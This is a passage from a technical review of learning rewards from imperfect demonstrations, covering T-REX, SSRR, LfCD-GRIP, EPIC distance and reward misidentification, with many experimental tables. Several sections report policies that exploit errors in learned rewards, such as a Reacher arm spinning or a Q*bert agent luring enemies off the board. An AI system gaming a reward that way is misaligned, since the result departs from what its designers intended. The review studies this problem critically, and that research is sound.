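| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

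With single-skill demonstrators, maximum entropy fitting barely improved as more demonstrators were added, while the feasible-set method cut its initial error by almost nine-tenths. The demonstrators were all heading for the same corner but missed different shortcuts, so combining their demonstrations can correct their mistakes. The test would be harder if, say, twenty demonstrators all missed the same shortcut.

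The declared bound was 0.1 for every demonstrator, even in the version where one knew a single portal and another knew all twenty. The bounds therefore didn't identify the better demonstrators, and some of the improvement may come from the comparison with the baseline policy, which the maximum entropy method didn't have. The measure is the same kind of shortfall as the gap, so the table doesn't show how well a robot trained on the learned reward would navigate to the corner. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking method because it had performed worse than the other two and needed an ordering that the test didn't provide.

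These results do not cover continuous control, and nobody has yet shown that declared bounds help a simulated robot run. The grid has 400 squares and five actions, and the theorems assume finite sets of states and actions. Kim and colleagues give a version for larger problems that uses neural networks and turns the constraints into penalties. They tested it only on a language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling tools, with five demonstrators who each knew one tool. On average, the learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for one with a single wrong tool 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy fitting.

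### Where the bounds come from

If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. Judging that performance again requires a person who can recognise good behaviour.

For a single demonstrator, the choice of bound can decide the answer. The runner's average shortfall depends on which reward is the true one, assuming again that speeds range from 0 to 3:

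| Possible reward | Her average shortfall |
|---|---|
| v (faster is always better) | 2.2 |
| −(v − 1.3)² (1.3 is best) | 0.36 |
| −(v − 0.8)² (0.8 is best) | 0.11 |

An upper bound of 0.2 on the demonstrator's suboptimality leaves only the reward that peaks at 0.8, the one standard fitting returns. A bound of 0.5 also admits the peak at 1.3, and a bound of 2.5 admits all three rewards. No upper bound can admit the reward for speed and exclude the peak at 0.8, because an upper bound never excludes a reward under which she performs well. Excluding that peak while keeping the reward for speed requires either a lower bound, such as that she falls at least 0.3 short of optimal, or other demonstrators whose bounds conflict with the peak at 0.8.

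A bound is also harder to state than a ranking because it is in units of the hidden reward. A coach can say that one run was better than another without knowing the reward formula, but to say that a run is within 0.2 of the best possible, the coach needs to know what 0.2 means and how good the best run would be. In racing, lap times could provide the bound, but a company willing to judge its drivers by lap time could use lap time directly as the cost.

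## Human demonstrators compared with half-trained programs

In most of the simulated-robot experiments so far, the poor demonstrator was a program that researchers had half-trained on the true reward. Such programs are easy to make and can produce any number of bad runs. Their demonstrations are also unusually informative. Training adjusts the program to increase the true reward, so a later version usually differs from an earlier one in ways that raise that reward. Comparing their recordings therefore shows how behaviour improves, which is what the learned reward has to capture.

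People's attempts can also differ for reasons unrelated to the true reward. Suppose that reward depends only on speed. Training a program on it will tend to change the program's posture only if the change makes it faster. In a group of people, the fast runners might lean forward out of habit. Even a perfect ranking of the group's runs would then fit a reward for leaning forward as well as a reward for speed.

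### The mistakes people make

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, recorded 40 passers-by in the lobby of a university building as each remotely controlled a robot arm to take a topping from a shelf and pour it onto an ice cream. People approached the task differently, and some of their inefficiency came from trying things out rather than from slips with the controls. Someone might move the arm left only to see how it responds, but standard fitting would count the movement as part of the goal.

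People also notice their mistakes and try to fix them. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) lists errors such as missing the object, bumping the arm into a shelf and pushing too hard or too softly. The demonstrators retried or compensated in every case, though some never finished the task. The robot trained on all the recordings, including the failures, learned to correct its own mistakes. A demonstration with a mistake and a recovery would rank below a clean one, but it shows the robot how to recover.

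Chen and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis that traces poor human demonstrations to five sources: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, too narrow a range of situations, and a wrongly specified intention. A half-trained program can't reproduce the last of these, because the experimenter sets its goal. It also doesn't try to teach. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) simulates teachers who deliberately steer towards high-reward or low-reward states to point them out to the robot, even though visiting a low-reward state lowers the demonstration's return.

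Consistent human errors can be easier to handle than random ones. The model in *Supervised Reward Inference*, which learns from behaviour paired with known rewards, did substantially better with consistent errors than with noisy ones, as long as different rewards still led to different behaviour. If a teacher always stops ten centimetres short, a model trained on her demonstrations with known targets can add the ten centimetres back, but it can't do this for someone who stops at random. Maximum entropy fitting, by contrast, averages out random slips but keeps the consistent error.

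The source of the demonstrations can also change which algorithm looks best. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents on simulated continuous-control tasks while varying more than 50 design choices. AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations from programs, while GAIL's worked best with human ones. They conclude that testing only on demonstrations from programs may favour algorithms that do badly with human demonstrations. However, their human data covered just two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. Their programs were also fully trained, so the study doesn't show how a half-trained program compares with a clumsy person.

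Successful demonstrations can differ in usefulness. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a policy trained on synthetic demonstrations succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for one trained on the same number of human demonstrations, although the experiment kept only synthetic runs that succeeded. The arm moved differently in the two sets. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, motion planners produce smoother, more direct movements than human operators, while reinforcement learning may find strategies that no person would demonstrate.

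### Human players and human judges

The T-REX study includes two experiments that test whether T-REX can learn from human play and human judgement. Both use Atari games, which aren't continuous control because the player chooses from a short list of joystick and button actions.

In the first experiment, Brown and colleagues chose 12 recordings of novice players per game from a public dataset and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice on three of the five games, scoring 6,869 against 875 on Q\*bert, 1,092 against 470 on Space Invaders, and 20,000 against 4,210 on Video Pinball. It lost on Ms Pacman, with 551 against 1,360, and on Montezuma's Revenge, with 0 against 2,600. Both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. T-REX also scored 0 on Hero, a similar game, when the demonstrations came from a program, so human error is probably not the main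 problem in these games.

In the second experiment, people supplied the rankings but a PPO agent played the games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair, took the most common one, and dropped pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "Not Sure". This left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game.

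| Game | Best demonstration | Crowd accuracy | T-REX, crowd ranking | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 63.0% | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 88.1% | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | 79.6% | −13 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 80.4% | 655 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 84.7% | 1,005 | 1,033 |

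T-REX beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games when trained on crowd rankings and on seven when trained on true rankings. The difference came from Enduro and Pong. Brown and colleagues write that the crowd's accuracy ranged from 63% to 88%, but their table lists 58.6% for Enduro, not far above guessing.

The accuracy of the crowd's rankings did not reliably predict how well T-REX performed. On Beam Rider, more than a third of the crowd's choices were wrong, yet T-REX did as well as with true rankings. On Pong, about a fifth were wrong and it failed. This is possibly because mistakes matter less when the two demonstrations being compared are nearly equal, while the accuracy figure counts every mistake the same. Chance also affects the scores, since each comes from the best of three training runs.

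Neither experiment used people as both players and judges. In one, people played and their games were ranked perfectly. In the other, people judged a program that was improving as measured by the true reward. If novices had ranked their own games, a misunderstanding of the rules could have affected both the play and the ranking.

### A table-tennis stroke taught by hand

Chen and colleagues tested SSRR on a real robot, a seven-jointed Sawyer arm that had to return table-tennis balls with topspin. Topspin makes the ball drop sharply after it crosses the net. They demonstrated five strokes by moving the arm by hand, a method called kinesthetic teaching. They describe the strokes as slow, with little spin, and say the ball barely cleared the net. The researchers appear to have given the demonstrations themselves, so it isn't clear whether these were their best efforts.

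The uniformly random actions that SSRR used in simulation were not possible on the real arm, because its controller takes a speed for each joint. Chen and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise to the joint-speed commands at nine levels, from 0 to 8. The level set how many random disturbances went into the original movement, which stayed smooth. They report that the strokes clearly got worse as the level rose, but they give no figures that could be compared with the S-shaped curves they found in simulation.

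| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball speed (pixels per second) | 122.8 | 107.1 | 162.0 |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second squared) | 319.0 | 331.0 | 363.6 |
| Success rate | Not given | 20% | 75% |

SSRR's returns were 32% faster than those in the demonstrations. Downward acceleration, the measure of spin, rose by 14%, although Chen and colleagues claim 40% more topspin in their abstract. Part of that acceleration comes from gravity, which is constant, so spin could have risen by more than 14%, but they don't show how they arrived at 40%.

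The speed and spin figures for SSRR cover ten successful strokes and leave out the quarter of its attempts that failed. The result is still encouraging because speed and spin are physical measurements that don't depend on the learned reward. The SSRR strokes also scored higher on the learned reward, 86 against 62 for the demonstrations, but this is weak evidence because the policy was trained to maximise that reward.

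### When the controls hold the demonstrator back

Sometimes a person knows exactly how to do a task but can't demonstrate it. A game controller might move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so the operator moves it across, then forward, then down, when the arm could have moved diagonally. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, call this person a constrained demonstrator, someone who can use only some of the robot's actions in each state and makes the best use of those. The slow runner fits this definition if only her legs keep her from going faster.

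Their method, LfCD-GRIP, learns a reward from the states alone, so it doesn't treat the restricted actions as preferences. It starts with a proximity network that estimates how close each state is to the goal. If a demonstration reaches the goal at step T, the target for the state at step t is

f(s_t) = δ^(T − t)

where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal scores 1 and a state 20 steps earlier scores 0.36. The reward for each move is the increase in proximity. Because of discounting, progress is worth more the sooner it comes, which favours quick routes.

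An earlier version of this approach pushes the proximity of all the states the robot visits during training towards zero. The aim is to stop the network from overrating unfamiliar states, but it also discourages shortcuts, since a shortcut passes through states the demonstrator never reached. LfCD-GRIP gives some of these states a better score, in three steps:

1. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off. If the predictions for a state vary no more than they do for demonstrated states, it treats the state as reliable.
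2. It looks for stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in reliable states.
3. It fills in the states between them by assuming steady progress from one end to the other.

Suppose the robot takes four moves to get from a state 20 demonstrator-steps from the goal to one 10 demonstrator-steps away. The three states in between count as 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps away, with proximities of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.53. The robot now earns reward at every step of the shortcut. Early in training, LfCD-GRIP ignores most of these filled-in values because the network's confidence estimates can be wrong. When Li and colleagues removed this precaution in one task, the policy failed to learn.

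In a grid where the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, the demonstrated route took 32 steps, and the best route using diagonal moves took 24. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, and no other method beat the demonstrator. In a maze with continuous control, the demonstrator had a tenth of the robot's acceleration and averaged 264 steps. LfCD-GRIP took about 100, and the earlier proximity method took 113. Most of the improvement in the maze came from rewarding progress on a robot that could accelerate faster, and the filled-in values added a little more.

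The real-robot test used a WidowX arm to grasp and lift a cube. People gave 550 demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller to move one axis at a time. On the physical arm, the LfCD-GRIP policy finished in 12 seconds and a behavioural clone took 100. That is about eight times faster, though Li and colleagues report ten. This was their only task with human demonstrators. In the other tasks, the demonstrations came from planners or scripts with artificially restricted movements, so most of the evidence concerns constraints that the experimenters knew exactly.

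LfCD-GRIP needs a task with a goal, and it assumes that reaching the goal sooner is better. A person using a robot to carry a full cup may move slowly because the controller is awkward or because she doesn't want to spill. LfCD-GRIP would speed up in both cases unless spilling also prevented the robot from reaching the goal.

### Whether the good behaviour must already be in the data

Li and colleagues contrast their approach with T-REX, D-REX and SSRR. In an appendix, they write that such methods assume the demonstrations already contain near-optimal behaviour and try to uncover it.

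The results of those methods contradict this, since T-REX on Hopper and D-REX on HalfCheetah far outperformed their best demonstrations. The demonstrations' scores cover whole runs, so a bad run could still have contained a few good hops that the learned reward favored. Q\*bert is harder to explain that way, because the T-REX policy trained on program demonstrations learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. Brown and colleagues report that this trick did not appear in the demonstrations.

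The claim fits confidence weighting better, because that method's basic identity requires some of the data to be optimal. Li and colleagues are also right that the experiments with T-REX, D-REX and SSRR gave the learner the same body and range of actions as the demonstrator. But T-REX's loss doesn't require this. Its reward depends only on the states, so a robot with a wider range of movement could optimise it too.

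T-REX needs demonstrations that differ in quality. A competent operator held back by the same controller every time may produce 50 equally good demonstrations, which leaves nothing to rank. D-REX and SSRR could still generate worse versions by adding noise. Li and colleagues tried SSRR on one of their restricted tasks, pushing an object with a simulated arm, and report that it failed to learn a successful policy. They don't say why, and they didn't test T-REX or D-REX.

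### Progress reports and corrections

Yu and colleagues argue that untrained people find it very hard to compare demonstrations, especially unfinished ones, so they asked for a progress score instead, from 0 (not started) to 100 (complete). SARM gets similar information from subtask boundaries. In one study, two groups of 18 people watched the same videos of a robot making tea. One group reported progress, and the other rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100. The table shows the average answers at the end of each video.

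| What the robot did | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Missed the stirrer but went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the beginning and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

People gave a failed attempt a rating of 91.0, apparently because they judged the robot's latest movements, which looked fine, and not the state of the task. Answers about progress were also more consistent from person to person and took no longer to give. But they barely differed between a cup that the robot placed carefully and one that it dropped, so a reward learned from progress alone would teach a robot to make tea but not to handle the cup gently.

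People can also correct a robot by pushing it as it moves. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) simulates someone who wants the robot arm to carry a cup closer to the table but also tends to pull it towards her own body. A learner that updated all its reward weights after each push wrongly learned that she wanted the cup near her, and she had to push again to undo this. Updating only one weight per push reduced the problem. The experimenters chose this bias, though it is plausible for a person.

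Some recent work on physical robots allows for poor human input but does not try to recover a cost. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) lets an operator take over while the robot practises. Its algorithm, SiLRI, uses the uncertainty of the operator's interventions in each state to set how tightly they constrain the policy there. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) also learns a policy, by separating the action a teacher meant to show from the one she showed. LfCD-GRIP learns a reward from people's restricted demonstrations, but those people were controlling a simulated arm.

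### Critiques in words

A critique can explain what was wrong with an action and how to improve it, which a score or a rank can't. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short text to every state and action in a dataset, describing the stage of the task, whether the action is good, and which way to move.

They first train a small language model to predict this text from the state and action, using both good and bad demonstrations. They then freeze the model and use it to train a policy on the expert's recordings. For each expert state, the program measures how well the policy's action predicts the critique of the expert's action. The added loss is

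max(0, L_policy − L_expert)

where each L is the language model's prediction error on that critique. If the error is 0.5 for the expert's action and 1.4 for the policy's, the penalty is 0.9. Once the policy's action predicts the critique as well as the expert's does, the penalty disappears.

Yang and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks. They also tried reducing the critiques to a single number or to three categories, one for each part of the text. The table gives success rates for two of the tasks, with behavioural cloning as the starting point.

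| Use of the critiques | Putting a lid on a box | Pushing two blocks to targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 34.4% |
| One number | 63.6% | 38.8% |
| Three categories | 82.0% | 40.4% |
| Full text | 80.4% | 47.2% |

On the lid task, the categories did as well as the text, so the advantage came from separating the three kinds of information, not from the wording. The text helped more with the blocks, where several strategies work. A cost reduces each step to one number, so it would probably lose some of what a critic can explain.

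Hand-written rules, rather than a person, generated these critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object, so the designer had to know what good behaviour looked like at each stage. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the critiques instead, success on the lid task fell to 55.2%, about the same as when the rule-based critiques were shuffled at random. Its advice on which way to move agreed with the rules only 18.8% of the time. Using a larger language model to predict the text recovered some of the loss, and with a different type of policy it slightly outperformed the rules. People might give better advice than o4-mini, but their wording would vary more than the rules' did, and Yang and colleagues found that wordier critiques worked less well even when they were accurate.

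Language can also help a learner infer a cost directly. A survey, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), describes Masked IRL, which combines demonstrations with language and uses a language model to identify which parts of the state matter to the task. If a coach said that only speed counts, the learner could ignore the posture of the runners who happened to lean forward, which it could not learn to do from any ranking of their runs.

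## Whether an extrapolated cost matches what the demonstrator wanted

A robot that learned to value leaning forward as well as speed could still outrun all the runners it learned from, so its success wouldn't show that it had learned what they wanted. Three claims in work on suboptimal demonstrations are easy to confuse: that the learned policy beats the demonstrator, that the learned cost correlates with the true one, and that the learned cost is the one the demonstrator intended. Each must be measured separately, and the first two can be true without the third.

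### Measuring each claim

A policy's true return shows whether it beats the demonstrator, but only in the environment where it was tested. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe two rewards for a small grid world that lead a robot along the same route past a cliff, as long as every move goes in the chosen direction. On a slippery floor, the best routes differ, because one of the rewards makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile. A test on a firm floor would miss this difference. Judging a reward by the policy trained on it can also make a good reward look bad, if reinforcement learning fails to find the policy that scores best under it.

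Experimenters measure correlation by adding up the learned reward over each of many runs and comparing the totals with the true returns. The result depends on which runs they include. For instance, the slow runner's two candidate rewards correlate at 0.98 over the speeds in her recordings but at −0.46 over speeds from 0 to 3.

Gleave and colleagues address the third claim by comparing two rewards without training a policy. Their measure, the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, ignores differences that never change the best policy, such as scale and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a door can add a small bonus for each step towards it and a matching penalty for each step away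 without changing the best route.

EPIC cancels any shaping by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so it has no effect on the total. The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

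The choice of transitions matters here too. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. They designed one reward, Mirage, to make the measures give misleading results. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC, random runs | EPIC, expert runs | EPIC, mixed runs | True return of a policy trained on it |
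|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random runs alone or expert runs alone, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences does, because those runs almost never reach the misleading spot. When the two kinds of run were mixed, EPIC revealed the problem but correlation barely did. The distance between returns that Gleave and colleagues report for the mixed runs corresponds to a correlation of 0.945. SSRR's learned rewards for HalfCheetah and Hopper had correlations of about 0.94, which is not high enough to rule out a reward that peaks in the wrong place. Mirage is an artificial case, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

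AIRL's row is more worrying because nobody designed that reward to fail. The policy AIRL trained alongside the reward scored −5.4, almost as good as a policy trained on the true reward, but a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. A learner can therefore match its demonstrator while its reward is badly wrong in states its policy doesn't visit.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a small EPIC distance doesn't limit regret as a share of the range of possible returns. A small distance under the paper's own family of measures does limit it, and in small random environments one of these measures correlated better with regret than EPIC did (0.856 against 0.778). The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions. On Reacher, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards and 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite, on a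 scale from 0 to 2. Such estimates are precise enough to rank several learned rewards for a robot, but not to certify any one of them.

All of these measures require the true reward. That reward is known when the demonstrator is a program half-trained on it, but not when the demonstrator is a person, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't be determined from the person's behaviour alone. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This would help if the methods made independent mistakes, but methods trained on the same recordings could all pick up the same false pattern.

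### The argument for extrapolation

The case for trusting an extrapolated cost rests on four premises:

1. The ordering of the runs reflects the goal.
2. The network's inputs contain what matters to the goal.
3. Whatever separates bad runs from mediocre ones also separates good runs from better ones.
4. The optimiser stays where the learned cost is accurate.

If all four hold, a policy that does well under the learned cost should also do well by the demonstrator's standards.

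Tien, He and colleagues (2022) test this argument most thoroughly, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three tasks. One was Reacher, and the other two involved a simulated patient. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food to the patient's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded runs in which random actions replaced none, some or all of the expert's, as in D-REX. They compared every pair of 324 runs by true return, which gave 52,326 labelled pairs, and trained a reward network on these pairs with T-REX's pairwise loss. They checked the network on 1,770 pairs of new runs and trained a policy to maximise its output.

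| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | True return with learned reward | True return with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

The failure came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning. On Reacher, the learned reward gave the failing policy a total of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, and it also ranked the two policies in the wrong order on the other tasks. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behaviour when a policy maximises it.

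The learner learned the wrong reward even under favorable conditions. Every label was correct, the network received everything the true reward depended on, and the data included the expert's clean runs. T-REX and D-REX have a harder task because they must extrapolate from poor runs to good ones.

The test accuracies are also less impressive than they look. Tien and colleagues used six noise levels. If they divided the test runs evenly among the levels, about 85% of the test pairs compared runs at different levels. If noisier runs were also always worse, a reward that measured only noise would rank all of those pairs correctly and, with chance accuracy on the rest, get about 92% right overall. The 92.8% accuracy on Itch Scratching could therefore come from a reward that measures almost nothing about scratching.

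More data raised accuracy but did not fix the policies. On Reacher, increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### When some labels are wrong

T-REX still worked on Hopper with about 15% of pairs mislabelled. Much smaller error rates did serious damage in experiments by Tien and colleagues, who simulated four imperfect judges. One made random errors, mostly on close pairs. Another weighted the end of a run more than the beginning. A third skipped any pair in which both runs were bad, and the last got 10% of the pairs wrong at random. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies became much worse. The judge who erred on close pairs mislabelled fewer than 3% of them, and giving the learner more of that judge's comparisons seemed to make the policy worse.

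The EPIC distances for Feeding suggest why accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the states in the training runs, the reward learned from this judge was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130). These gaps are small and averaged over only three training runs, but they are consistent with how the policies performed.

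### What the network can see

In another Feeding test, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the arm spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. The set-up evidently differed from the one in the table, where the fully informed reward reached only 60%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it couldn't see the food either. A robot may therefore need less information to do a task than it takes to learn the reward for that task.

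This matters for T-REX, whose state-only networks can't directly penalise effort. On the running robots, the hand-written control penalty filled the gap.

Irrelevant inputs can also distort the learned reward. Reacher's true reward depends on the distance from fingertip to target and on the size of the action, but the network also received the joint angles and speeds. In the training runs, higher joint speed came with slightly higher reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. The arm could spin far faster than it had in any training run, so the speed term outweighed everything else, and the policy folded the arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy dramatically but test accuracy only slightly, so a researcher judging by accuracy would have had little reason to remove them.

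Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of lives in T-REX's Atari images before training, so that the network couldn't use them as shortcuts for ranking the demonstrations. This works if the designer can tell which inputs are shortcuts.

Sometimes a network receives the right information in a form it can't use. For example, a proper scratch requires contact at the itchy spot, some movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network had all these quantities but never learned to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Adding one input indicating whether a scratch had just happened improved performance drastically. But to compute that input, an engineer has to write much of the cost by hand.

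### When a pattern stops holding

In Feeding, the data included good and bad runs, but nearly all approached the mouth from the front and very few overshot it. Moving the spoon towards the head therefore almost always improved the result, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs couldn't have helped, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which matters to the task.

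T-REX's result on the Atari game Pong has a similar explanation. The best demonstration lost by 6 points, and the average one by almost 16. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward was higher for long, close games. Losing players who last longer probably lose by less, whereas a strong player can win quickly. The T-REX policy lost by only 2 points on average, which was better than any demonstration, even though it was trained with a reward for long, close games rather than for winning.

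On Q\*bert, the learned reward correlated poorly with the true score, yet the policy far outscored every demonstration, partly by luring an enemy off the board, a trick that no demonstration showed. Judged by score, this is a success, but a demonstrator who was trying to change the colour of every step might disagree. Comparing scores cannot show whether the policy did what the demonstrator wanted.

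The policy trained on T-REX's learned reward scored 0 on Hero, and inspecting the reward network gave little warning of this. Brown and colleagues masked small patches of the image to see which ones changed the predicted reward. The patches around the character, the explosion and the wall mattered most, which seems sensible. The network also correctly predicted the lowest reward for a frame in which the player's own bomb killed the character.

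The premise does hold in some games. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstrator had achieved. Predicted and true returns agreed well in five of the eight games, including for runs much better than any demonstration.

### Where the optimiser goes

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise predicted reward, which can lead it to states where the prediction is too high. Suppose a learned reward is correct except in one state, where it is too high by 10, and that state makes up 1 in 10,000 of the recorded steps. The average error on the recordings is 0.001, but for a policy that reaches this state and stays there, the error is 10 at every step.

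The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC contains the same multiplier. If D is the distance between the learned reward and the true reward R, the policy that is optimal under the learned reward falls short of the best true return by at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither the learned policy nor the truly optimal one ever makes a transition with more than K times its probability in the coverage distribution. In the example, K would be at least 10,000. If the policy makes a transition that the comparison left out, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

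The bound is loose even with perfect coverage. With rewards of +1 or −1 and a discount of 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can fall short by more than 200. The bound is at least 1,600 times D, so it is informative only if D is below 0.125. Test accuracy on ranked pairs does not come with such a bound.

A bigger network can make the mismatch worse. Tien and colleagues compared networks of two sizes. The larger one was closer to the true reward on the training states (a distance of 0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller one) but further from it on the states that the policies reached (0.707 against 0.598).

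Penalising the policy for leaving the recorded states produced worse policies in experiments by Tien and colleagues. Their penalty used a classifier trained to distinguish the recorded states and actions from those of a policy. The classifier stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the policy exploited the classifier's errors as well as the reward's. TROFI's penalty on unrecorded actions worked better, but TROFI never lets the policy explore, and its penalty also limits extrapolation.

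### Why running robots make an easy test

Much of the evidence for extrapolation in continuous control comes from robots that have to run forward. Tien and colleagues also tried HalfCheetah, where the learned rewards were much better. With 7,140 comparisons, the expert scored about the same under the learned reward as the policy trained on it, and with 52,326 the expert scored far higher. The policies still performed worse than the expert, at least in the second case because reinforcement learning failed to fully optimize the learned reward. They attribute the better rewards to the simplicity of the task. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

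On a task where faster is better at every speed, what separates bad behavior from mediocre also separates good from better. In Feeding, by contrast, moving the spoon forward helps only until it reaches the mouth. Many of the successes in earlier sections come from tasks of the first kind, in which the robot had to run farther, hit a ball harder or reach a goal sooner. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) concludes that researchers can't easily use the standard Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks to test for what it calls reward confusion.

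The learned reward can also be wrong when the goal is simple. In HalfCheetah, where the goal is to move forward, the reward learned from only 780 comparisons gave a higher score to a policy with a true return of 1,627 than to the expert, whose true return was 3,447. In Ant, which has the same goal, T-REX fell far short of the best demonstration when trained on the 40-run set.

### Choosing results by their true return

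Researchers often train several policies and report the one with the highest true return. T-REX's Atari scores are the best of three training runs, and the D-REX and SSRR experiments used similar selection. Suppose returns from separate training runs are normally distributed with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500, and the best demonstration scored 2,200. A typical run would score below that demonstration, but the best of three runs would average about 2,420 and the best of five about 2,580. Selection alone would therefore make a method that usually falls short of the best demonstration appear to beat it. T-REX's results on the running robots avoid this problem because they average five training runs.

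Selecting the best training run is especially misleading here because reward confusion can affect some runs and not others. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built six grid-world tasks with false clues. In three of these, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and end there, still water is a sign of success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. The methods they compared differed mainly in how many of five training runs ended up rewarding the false clue. Reporting only the best run would have hidden most of that difference.

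Tuning a method against the true return can have the same effect. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes a similar risk for hand-written rewards, which can overfit when designers adjust them by trial and error. On a real task, the nearest substitute for the true return is a person's judgement of the learned behaviour.

### Wider data and further questions

Gleave and colleagues recommend comparing rewards over a broad range of plausible transitions, and the same advice applies to training rewards. The Feeding reward, for example, needed training runs in which the spoon went past the mouth. Random noise rarely produces such runs, and to record them on purpose, someone has to foresee the mistake.

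If a judge ranks the learner's own attempts, nobody has to predict where the learned reward is too high, because the attempts go there. The evidence that this works is mixed. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten runs from the latest policy, ranked them against one another and against the earlier runs, and continued training the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the policies were still poor.

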